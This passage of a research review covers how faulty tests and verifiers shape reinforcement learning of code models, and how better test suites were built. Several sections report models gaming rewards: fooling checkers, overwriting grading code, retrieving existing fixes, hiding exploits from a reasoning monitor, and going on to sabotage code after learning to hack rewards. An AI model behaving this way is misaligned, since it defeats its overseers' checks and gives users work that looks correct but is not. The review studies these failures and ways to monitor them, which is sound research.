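Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker's errors depend on the answer it is checking. They chose sums of decimal numbers because the right answer can always be computed, which let them track true accuracy alongside the reward. Two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. The researchers then introduced faults into the checker, one at a time.

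Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and so nearly all correct answers at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally, while OLMo learned to fool the software that identified the language. These workarounds succeeded because both models could find some form of correct answer that passed. When a checker rejects everything from one subject area, a model has no way around it and stops improving in that area. A coding test that requires an unstated function name, as in the pylint task, is closer to this kind of blanket rejection.

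Systematic false positives had more varied effects. With a checker that accepted approximately correct sums, accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum, because by about step 50 almost every answer earned a reward, which left little to learn from. Two other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added a polite opening to mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake programs with invented outputs, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

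To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage. They took all the answers containing a trigger $t$, written $S_t$, and averaged the advantage $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Common triggers with a positive value lead to a plateau, while those with a negative value lead to collapse because the behaviour that comes with them conflicts with the task. Rare triggers with a negative value tend to disappear before the optimizer can reinforce them.

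The checker's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers narrowed the range of accepted sums to only those above or only those below the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to give sums that were consistently too high or too low. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

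These were artificial faults in an arithmetic task. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar in code when they had a language model predict test results instead of running the tests. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the trained model later got worse at the real tests while its rewards kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a model could alter the code that graded it. One small model eventually exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

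### What a real suite's false positives did

A natural suite may be less dangerous than these deliberately faulty checkers, because a model has to happen to write a wrong program that passes before training can reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on two sets of tests for the same 250 MBPP problems. One set was the original tests, about three per problem, and the other came from MBPP+, a project that generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Both arms used the same models, random seeds and amount of training, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

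The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but this made almost no difference to what the model could do. After 400 steps, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than the one trained on the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and two other small models showed the same pattern.

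Zhang looked for signs that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests and found none. False positives made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning, though the paper puts that share at about 15% in one place and 8.82% in another. Untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs also looked like real attempts to solve the problem, and in one group of 55 that failed the same problem, no two were identical. This resembles the first case in the three-class example, where correct programs and the shortcut earn equal rewards and false positives remain a constant one-seventh of passing programs.

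False positives are also hard to identify. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests had rejected in the main experiment and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that broke the problem's rules, or because they ran out of time. So the experiment compared a lenient suite with one that was sometimes too strict, and the harms of the two may have partly offset each other.

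A check that takes little compute predicted on which problems false positives would be common. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems where this check found a weakness, 45.9% of rewarded programs during training were false positives, against 2.1% on the others. A trainer could use the check to decide which suites to repair, though it covers only the mistakes the model makes before training.

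Zhang's experiment is the best evidence here on a suite that people use, but it covers small models, short problems and a few hundred steps. The models had no project history to search and no shared test files to change. The experiment also can't rule out losses smaller than 1.5 points, the margin Zhang set in advance.

### False positives or false negatives?

The clearest comparison in code comes from Rad and colleagues, who set $J$ to 0.3 in two ways, once mostly with false positives and once mostly with false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6 with mostly false positives, 16.0 with mostly false negatives, and 20.8 with clean rewards. Both kinds of error lowered the score by much more than the 1.4 points between them. False positives did more harm, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's prediction that false negatives slow the final approach in very long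 training, but this run lasted only two passes over the data.

Plesner and colleagues state in the revised version of their paper that their experiment can't show that avoiding false positives should come first, though some readers have taken it as support for that view. When they drew the two kinds of error separately for a whole group, swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, so they could not tell the effects of the two kinds apart.

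False negatives do harm in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small model that rechecks maths answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Restoring the correct ones raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Still, the worst outcomes in these studies, in which a model loses ability it had, come mainly from false positives that the model can produce at will. In the three-class example, the two errors make each other worse, because the shortcut wins only when some correct programs are rejected.

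### Faulty tasks in agent training

Coding agents can run commands, read files and sometimes use the internet, so they have many more ways to earn an undeserved reward than models that write a single function. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind of verification, but Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had described in June how it trains such agents, in *The Verification Horizon*. The team builds its tasks from merged pull requests and checks the tests by running them on the code before and after the original fix, as SWE-bench does.

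That check doesn't show whether the tests match the instruction. Some of the instructions were a few words long, and others pointed to private chat messages that an agent couldn't read. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the request or expected a typing error from the original code. To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge, a language model that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then assesses whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check the requested behaviour.

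The team compared the judge's answers with labels from human annotators. Given worked examples and the original fix, the judge scored 90.8 out of 100 on clarity and 81.2 on the match between tests and instruction, using a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. Assessing the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. The filter therefore makes a fair number of mistakes itself.

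Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it solved often. A trainer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just difficult, and keeps them for when the model improves, will therefore keep many that no honest solution can pass. In GRPO, such a task mostly wastes computation, because the solutions in each group all get the same reward and so provide no learning signal.

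An otherwise impossible task becomes harmful if one attempt passes by a shortcut. If that is the only pass in a group of eight, the advantage formula gives it +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each passing attempt on an easy task where seven of eight pass. The shortcut therefore gets the strongest reinforcement that a group of eight can give. This is consistent with Wu and Tang's experiment, in which models adopted exploits most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

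The Qwen Team then trained a model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team plots the difference as training curves but gives no numbers. Two of these benchmarks have serious faults of their own, and OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, so they measure improvement only roughly. Even so, the result suggests that removing mismatched tests is worth losing some training tasks.

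### Monitoring what the agent does

A good suite checks the final code, not how the agent produced it. If an agent finds the original developers' fix and copies it, the code is correct and the suite rightly passes it. The reward then teaches the agent to look for answers instead of working them out, even though the pass isn't a false positive in the usual sense. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents kept finding other ways to get the answers.

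The team reviewed its agents' attempts and compared the pass rate for each suspicious behaviour with the overall rate of 60%. Tampering with the tests or the grading code was associated with lower pass rates, perhaps because the team had already blocked the easiest ways to do it. The main exception was retrieving an existing solution, which occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed. This is only a weak correlation, but it means the reward slightly favoured retrieving solutions.

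The team then added a monitor to training. It records the agent's commands, file edits and network use, and compares them with a list of patterns that suggest a shortcut. A match reduces the reward. After each stage of training, another agent checks a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The Qwen Team concludes more broadly that tests must develop along with the model.

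The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. "Hacked" attempts passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and "clean" attempts passed without triggering it. The total is the sum of the two.

| | Without the monitor in training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked solutions | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All solutions that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

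The total fell by almost 8 points. An ordinary benchmark counts only passes, so it would have ranked the model trained without monitoring higher, even though more than 40% of that model's passes involved a suspected shortcut.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The same monitor penalised the agent during training and determined which solutions counted as clean, so if the agent learned a shortcut missing from the list, solutions that used it would also count as clean. The monitor can also flag harmless attempts. An independent review of a sample of clean solutions would show how much of the gain is real. Still, the number of clean solutions rose by half, which would be hard to explain if the agent had only stopped taking shortcuts.

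### Does learned exploitation spread?

Exploits spread most directly within one training environment. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that found ways to avoid proper testing altogether. Because many coding tasks shared the same testing set-up, a trick that worked on one could work on others. A second model caught much of this by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an exploit, moderate training helped, but too much produced a model that still exploited the tests and no longer mentioned doing so. The Qwen Team's monitor judges actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, but it puts the same kind of pressure on a model to avoid detection.

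Exploitation can also carry over from one stage of training to the next. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues gave models a task in which they could overwrite the test code. Gupta and Joshi report that six of the models first learned from another model's worked solutions, of which only 1.2% contained exploits. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the tests, and their real performance stalled without collapsing. Filtering the worked solutions for true correctness removed the bad examples and prevented the exploitation from carrying over. This is good evidence that the examples caused it in this case, although four of the six models trained on them exploited the tests rarely or never.

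Anthropic researchers found that learning to exploit coding environments can also lead a model to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about possible exploits, through training documents or instructions, and then trained it on real coding environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, as expected, but it also tried to sabotage code and cooperated with malicious users in separate evaluations. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

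The researchers think the model had come to associate exploiting tests with misconduct in general. They tested this by changing the training instructions to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed only how the instructions described the behaviour. It also suggests that ordinary false positives carry less of this risk because, as Zhang points out, a program with an unintentional error that passes weak tests involves no cheating.

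Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for the habit in finished models working on problems they had not seen before. Nearly every model searched the environment for an answer, although it contained none, starting in obvious places and moving to more obscure ones. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. The shortcut's concentration on hard problems fits this explanation, because that is where it gives the largest advantage. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that a capable agent searches everything within reach when it gets stuck. Telling the two apart would require comparing models trained with and without leaks, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

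## Does training on better tests produce a better coder?

Zhang found almost no difference between models trained on about three tests per problem and models trained on more than a hundred, but that experiment used short exercises. Contest problems are harder to test because many wrong programs fail only on large or unusual inputs, and contest sites keep most of their tests private. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that official tests are unavailable for 80% of problems, so training sets rely on generated tests of very uneven quality. Three projects replaced such tests with better ones and used reinforcement learning to train models on each version. All three reported gains from the better tests, mostly of one to three percentage points.

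### Tests that obey the problem's rules

Li and colleagues released CodeContests, a collection of 13,610 contest problems, alongside AlphaCode. They created many of its tests by mutation, which randomly changes existing inputs and can break a problem's rules. For example, if a problem asks for an order for tasks, some of which depend on others, a random change can make two tasks depend on each other, so that no valid order exists.

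*CodeContests+* keeps 11,690 of the problems and replaces all their tests. Its system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the problem, lists the limits on the input and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of a requested size and shape, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings.
2. Another model writes a validator, a program that checks an input against the limits and reports any that it breaks. The system tries the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which must be valid, and sends the validator back for correction if it rejects them.
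3. The validator checks every generated input. If one fails, the first model gets the reason and revises its generator.
4. A known correct solution runs on the valid inputs and produces the expected outputs.

The models write programs because they can't reliably write large inputs, such as a graph with a million points, directly. The main weakness is in step 2. If the model overlooks a rule, the sample inputs won't reveal the omission because they all satisfy that rule.

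When the researchers ran their validators on 1.18 million generated tests from the original CodeContests, only 67.1% passed. They measured the accuracy of the original and new tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts from the contest sites, covering 10,166 problems. For each problem, they calculated the TPR and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, or 1 − FPR. On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions because of invalid inputs and missing custom checkers. Almost twice as many problems reached 90% on both measures with the largest version of the new tests as with the original tests, which means a $J$ of at least 0.8.

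For the training comparison, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on worked reasoning and then trained it with DAPO on each dataset. A program earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. DAPO computes the same advantages from these rewards as it would from 1 and 0. The researchers evaluated the models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and averaged scores over 15 answers per problem.

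| LiveCodeBench problems | Trained on CodeContests | Trained on CodeContests+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | +0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | +2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | +1.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about which problems the two runs used. One passage describes the same set for both, while another describes one run on the original dataset and one on only the new problems that reached 90% on both measures. In the second case, some of the gain could come from dropping badly tested problems.

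Even if both runs had been given the same problems, they would have learned from different subsets of them. When tests reject nearly every correct program, all attempts at a problem usually fail, and DAPO discards problems with no successful attempts. About 40% of the problems in the accuracy check had tests this strict, so the model trained on the original tests probably learned from a narrower range of problems. Better tests help by making those problems usable, but this doesn't show that more accurate verdicts on the remaining problems also helped.

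### Which inputs expose wrong programs

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o write validators and generators, but they separated the inputs by purpose. The model wrote about ten small inputs itself and a program that produced 20 random ones within the problem's limits. If nearly every random input would have the same answer, such as "yes", it wrote a separate generator for each possible answer. For "hacking" inputs, it described incorrect solutions that contestants might try, then wrote generators for inputs that would make those solutions fail.

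In one problem, a program is given a row of squares with different heights and must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A slow program tries every starting square. On random heights, each walk soon ends, so the program finishes in time. On a hacking input with 100,000 steadily falling heights, it makes about five billion comparisons and exceeds the time limit.

To obtain expected outputs, He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem. If two solutions' outputs matched on more than 90% of the inputs, the researchers kept the inputs where they matched. About a quarter of the problems also needed a custom checker.

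The researchers compared these tests with those in TACO, a large collection of contest problems for which a language model had directly written additional inputs. Three language models each wrote ten programs per problem. For 653 problems from AtCoder, a contest site, the official tests gave the true verdicts. For 600 Codeforces problems, the researchers got verdicts by submitting a sample of the programs to the site. They reported recall (the same as the TPR) and precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. Precision also depends on how often the models write correct programs, so comparing suites by precision is fair only when they judge the same programs.

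The table covers AtCoder programs written by the weakest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Tests | Difficulty 3: correct programs that pass, of 82 | Difficulty 3: wrong programs that pass | Difficulty 4 and above: correct programs that pass, of 19 | Difficulty 4 and above: wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
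| TACO | 67 | 30 | 13 | 47 |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 73 | 100 | 18 | 155 |
| The same, plus random inputs | 72 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| The same, plus hacking inputs | 72 | 11 | 18 | 12 |

Random inputs, which can be much larger than those the model wrote directly, caught most of the wrong programs. Hacking inputs then removed more than half of the remaining false positives at difficulty 3, but only one on the hardest problems, where 12 of the 30 programs that passed the full suite were still wrong.

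The advantage also depended on whether people or language models wrote the programs. On human submissions to Codeforces, HardTests averaged 79.1% precision, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although its recall was higher. He and colleagues attribute this to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the language models' wrong programs but only 14.9% of the wrong programs written by people. The accuracy figures for CodeContests+ come from human submissions, so they may not predict how accurately its tests grade a model's programs during training.

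A later version, *HARDTESTGEN*, describes a dataset of 26,600 problems and reports a similar improvement in precision, 11.22 percentage points. Both versions depend on known correct solutions. He and colleagues also tried working without a known solution. They asked a language model for a slow but simple program and used its outputs as the expected answers on small inputs. On 165 AtCoder problems, 17.7% of wrong programs passed the resulting tests, compared with 32.5% for an earlier method in which the model wrote both the inputs and the answers.

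### When test quality mattered in training

He and colleagues then used their tests in three kinds of training. They scored each model on 105 LiveCodeBench problems by pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts.

In the first kind, a small model learned from solutions written by a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Training on all 46,600 solutions gave a pass@1 of 32.9%, while training on only the 13,000 that passed the tests gave 25.2%. Quantity mattered more than correctness here, but isolating the effect of correctness would require a comparison with 13,000 unfiltered solutions.

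The other two experiments started from Qwen3-4B. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 5,000 of its own solutions, choosing ones that passed, ones that failed, or a random selection. In the second, they trained it with GRPO and the all-pass reward on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
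| Own solutions that failed the tests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Own solutions chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Own solutions that passed the tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions lowered its pass@1 in every case, but the drop was smallest when the solutions had passed the tests. Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests also lowered pass@1 slightly, while reinforcement learning with the new tests raised it by only 0.9 points over the original model, or one problem out of 105.

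The difference in pass@10 is larger, 68 problems against 60. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the same problems the two models solved. If the model trained on HardTests solved every problem the other did plus eight more, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If it solved 14 that the other missed and missed six that the other solved, chance would do so about 12% of the time. The researchers also chose the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the best reward on validation problems from the first 100 steps of each run, so longer training might give a different result.

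TACO's tests had also rejected more than a quarter of correct AtCoder programs. Its suite was therefore both too lenient and too strict, and the suite it was compared with was better in both respects, so the experiment can't show which improvement helped.

### Fewer tests, chosen by the mistakes they catch

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a step that removes redundant tests. A language model first turns the problem's limits into code. For a problem about a row of boxes of colored candies, this code splits the input into its parts and checks that there are at most 50 boxes, that each holds between 1 and 50 candies, and that every candy is red, green or blue. The model then writes a generator for basic, corner and complex inputs. The system discards inputs that break the limits, runs a correct solution on the rest, and drops any that take too long. Between 52% and 76% of the tests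 remained, depending on the language model.

Running roughly a hundred tests on every program during training would take a lot of compute. To choose a smaller set, Ye and colleagues had models of different sizes write faulty solutions in the style of programmers with different levels of skill. They kept tests that exposed these faults, along with the longest and shortest inputs, and added randomly chosen tests to fill the remaining places. This left about 20 tests per problem.

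When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the full suites caught 95.6% of the faulty solutions and the reduced suites caught 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. However, the same method produced these faulty solutions and guided the choice of tests, so the figure for the reduced suites may be too high. Ye and colleagues also didn't measure how many correct submissions their tests reject.

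They trained four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench and the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python exercises.

| Model | Before training | TACO's tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
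| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper prints 56.7 in the first row, but its own scores for the three benchmarks give 53.9. Its headline gain of 3% to 5% is over the untrained models, so it includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself. Changing the tests added only 0.8 to 1.8 points.

For the two base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, this was small compared with the roughly 12 points they gained from reinforcement learning with the old tests. The two Instruct models gained only 2.4 and 0.7 points from the old tests, so the new ones made more difference by comparison. He and colleagues' model was also fairly strong before training, and it got slightly worse with TACO's tests. Perhaps a model that already avoids obvious mistakes needs tests that catch subtler ones, although none of these experiments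 was designed to check this.

Ye and colleagues also trained on KodCode, a dataset in which language models wrote the problems, solutions and tests. On 10,000 random problems, the rewards soon approached 1, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from, and its average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7, and adding Themis tests raised it to 58.8. Ye and colleagues blame false positives for the initial failure, but easy problems would also produce high rewards. The gain from the Themis tests is more informative because they were added after the filtering.

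### More tests or better tests?

These training experiments changed the number of tests and their quality together, and the two effects are easier to separate in the accuracy measurements. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has about 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original, yet over 80% more problems reached 90% on both accuracy measures. Running the same generators again, for up to 98 tests per problem, further increased the number of accurate suites. More tests therefore help, but a few valid and varied tests improved accuracy more than many bad ones did.

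A dataset can have many tests per problem on average and still have too few for many of its problems. TACO averages 63.5 tests per problem, but Ye and colleagues found that about 40% of its problems had five or fewer. The reduced Themis suites have fewer tests on average but gave better training results, perhaps because their tests are spread more evenly across problems.

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) makes a stronger case for using more tests, but it uses them to select programs rather than to train the model that writes them. That model writes several candidate programs, another model called CodeRM-8B writes tests, and the candidate that does best on them is chosen. Raising the number of tests from 1 to 100 improved the choice, especially on hard problems.

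The result doesn't transfer directly to training with an all-pass reward. When candidates are ranked by how many tests they pass, a bad test is only one of many that affect the ranking. Under an all-pass reward, a single bad test can reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a correct program passes all 25 tests in a suite about 78% of the time, but all 100 tests in a larger suite only 37% of the time. Adding tests without checking them can therefore reduce false positives while increasing false negatives.

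Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found that code coverage tracked fault detection only weakly once they controlled for the size of the test suite. Larger suites usually execute more code and also find more faults, which can make coverage look like a better guide than it is. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) likewise treats line coverage as insufficient and also measures how many faulty programs the tests reject. Ye and colleagues tried using coverage to choose tests for contest problems and found it ineffective, so they used faulty solutions instead.

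### Other explanations for the gains

None of the three projects reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. Averaging 15 answers per problem, as CodeContests+ does, reduces the noise in scoring a trained model but doesn't show how much another training run would differ. In Plesner and colleagues' small experiments, the 95% interval for the difference between two training conditions was almost five points wide, which is more than most of the gains here. All four Themis comparisons point the same way, which is mildly reassuring, but they share the same tests and much of the same training data. The researchers in each project were also testing a method they had built.

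Ye and colleagues' new dataset is smaller than the original because they lost some problems to cleaning and failed test generation. If those problems were unclear or unusually difficult, removing them could help training even without more accurate tests. The fairest comparison would use only problems that appear in both datasets and give both models the same number of useful groups.

The benchmarks can also give wrong verdicts. *CodeContests+* lists LiveCodeBench among the datasets without custom checkers, so LiveCodeBench may reject some correct programs. Lenient tests could hide a real gain, since a model that learned to avoid writing slow programs would score no higher for it on a benchmark that accepts slow programs.

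The Themis results allow a rough check because they include HumanEval and MBPP scores both with and without extra tests. If stricter training mainly taught the models to avoid subtle mistakes, the gains should be larger with the extra tests. Averaged over the four models, the gain on HumanEval was 0.8 points with the original tests and 1.4 with the extra ones, a difference of about one problem out of 164. On MBPP, the gains were 1.9 and 1.7 points. This is little evidence that the models became more careful about unusual cases, though short exercises may be a poor test of that.

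### What a null result would mean

Replacing a test suite with a better one can change what a model learns only if the two suites disagree about programs the model writes. An experiment that found no gain from better tests would therefore be hard to interpret without the rate of disagreement during training. A null result would be far more surprising at a rate of 30% than at 1%, where it would mostly mean that the model seldom made the mistakes that the new tests catch.

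Even frequent disagreement between the suites might do little harm when the wrong programs are almost right, as many in Zhang's experiment appeared to be, because rewarding a program that misses one case still reinforces the rest of its code. The new tests could also reject enough correct programs to cancel their benefit. Telling these explanations apart would require independently checking a sample of the programs on which the suites disagree.

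A null result also needs a margin, such as the 1.5 points Zhang set in advance. A single pair of runs on 105 problems couldn't rule out an effect of that size. Even a precise null result wouldn't justify using weak tests in a benchmark, because each wrong program that passes raises the score, whether or not it would have affected training.

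## What do large-input stress tests teach a model?

A better test suite helps most when it catches mistakes that a model makes often. Slow code is one of these, as He and colleagues found. Catching it requires stress tests, whose inputs are large or awkward enough that programs fail if they are too slow or only nearly correct.

### Why small tests accept slow programs

Suppose a program has to find out whether a list of $n$ items contains a duplicate. It can compare every item with every other, which takes about $n^2$ steps (a quadratic method), or it can sort the list and compare neighbours, which takes about $n \log_2 n$. At 100 million simple operations a second, the running times are:

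| Items in the list | Comparing every pair | Sorting first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 200,000 | 400 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

With a two-second limit, the quadratic program passes tests with lists of up to about 14,000 items. If the longest list in the suite has 1,000 items, correct code earns the same reward with either method. Training may then favour the slow method, because its simpler code is usually easier to get right.

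The structure of an input matters as well as its size, as in He and colleagues' example of steadily falling heights. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that looks for inputs on which a submitted program fails. In its example from the USA Computing Olympiad, a problem about cows playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, one program grouped cows with identical strategies and ran a loop $c^2$ times for each group of $c$ cows. The program received full marks on the official tests. The agent wrote an input in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy, so the loop had to run 40 billion times, and the program exceeded the time limit. An input with the same number of cows in small groups would not have exposed the fault.

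### Building a stress test

A stress test needs a generator because an input of 200,000 items is too long to type by hand. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that writes contest problems and their tests, uses three kinds of generator. The first lists every possible small input, which exposes faulty logic. The second produces random inputs at the extremes of the allowed range, which can make numbers overflow or lose precision. The third builds inputs that make slow methods run as long as possible, as in the cow example.

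The system then needs to check that each input obeys the problem's rules. That check can itself be faulty, so the agent in *CodeHacker* (2026) tests it first. The agent writes one illegal input and one legal input, and repairs the check if it wrongly accepts the first or wrongly rejects the second. The instructions in *HARDTESTGEN* allow the model to leave out any rule that it can't check in reasonable time, which is more likely to matter for large inputs.

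The trusted solution supplies the expected output and also shows that an input is reasonable. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) counts an input as exposing a wrong program only if the trusted solution runs normally on it while the other program gives a different answer, crashes or runs out of time.

The last decision is how much time to allow. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses three times the trusted solution's running time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. This lets correct programs pass if they are somewhat slower than the trusted one, but it also lets some very slow ones pass. If the trusted solution needs 0.04 seconds, every other program still gets 10 seconds. At the speed assumed above, a quadratic program would pass on lists of up to about 32,000 items, so a generous limit catches slow programs only when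 the inputs are very large.

### Six rewards from one suite

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, isolated the effect of input size on training. They took the tests from *CodeContests+* and defined a reward for a program $y$ that ignores every test above a chosen length:

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test whose input is shorter than } 10^k \text{ characters} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

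They trained a separate model for each $k$ from 2 to 6, and another on the whole suite, written $R_\infty$. With $k = 2$, most inputs hold at most a few dozen numbers, and brute force (trying every possibility) usually passes. Increasing $k$ only adds tests, so any program that passes under a stricter reward also passes under a looser one.

Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had been trained on worked examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. They used three settings. In pure reasoning, the model thinks and then submits one program. In tool use, it can run Python up to six times before submitting. In agentic coding, it works in a terminal for up to 72 turns. They repeated the pure-reasoning experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Within each experiment, all six runs started from the same weights and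 used the same problems.

The starting model for tool use had also learned from examples produced under a reward that favoured trying programs on large inputs before submitting them. Even the loosest run in that setting therefore began with a model that had some tendency to check speed.

The researchers scored every model on LiveCodeBench's full tests. They ran each problem's tests from the smallest input to the largest and stopped at the first failure. A failed attempt counted as a resource-limit failure if it exceeded the time or memory limit, a correctness failure if it gave a wrong answer or crashed, and a format error if the grader couldn't read the code.

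### Fewer slow programs, more wrong ones

The strictest reward did not produce the model that solved the most problems, even though, like the benchmark, it requires a program to pass every test, large or small. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter model in pure reasoning, averaged over three runs, with one standard deviation.

| | Trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
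|---|---|---|
| Hard problems: time or memory failures | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answers and crashes | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Whole benchmark: attempts that solved the problem | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

Stress tests halved the failures they were meant to prevent, but wrong answers rose by slightly more than those failures fell. The same trade-off appeared in all three settings. The larger model showed it only on hard problems, while the smaller model already showed it on medium ones. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how close a problem is to the limit of the model's ability. On an easier problem, the model can write a program that is both fast and correct, so strict tests lead to few additional wrong answers.

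The range of input sizes matters more here than the number of tests. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on the original CodeContests, which has more tests than its replacement but few large ones. On hard problems, 28.9% of the model's attempts exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 15.8% after training on the replacement. The original tests also include many invalid inputs, so input size may not explain the whole difference.

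One problem from the tool-use runs shows how the two models came to differ. Horizontal bars fall through a grid, and the program must report where each comes to rest. Both models first tried an efficient method that processes the bars in one pass, and both got it wrong. The model trained on small tests then switched to simulating the fall one row at a time, which passed on all five attempts. The model trained on all tests kept adjusting the single-pass method until it ran out of turns, and it failed on all five.

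The other problem is to find the largest palindrome with $n$ digits that is divisible by $k$, where $n$ can be 100,000. Both models first tried counting down from a row of nines and found that this took too long. The loosely trained model submitted that solution anyway. The strictly trained model switched to tracking which remainders each half-finished number could still reach, and its program finished in about half a second. It solved the problem only once in five attempts, while the loosely trained model never solved it.

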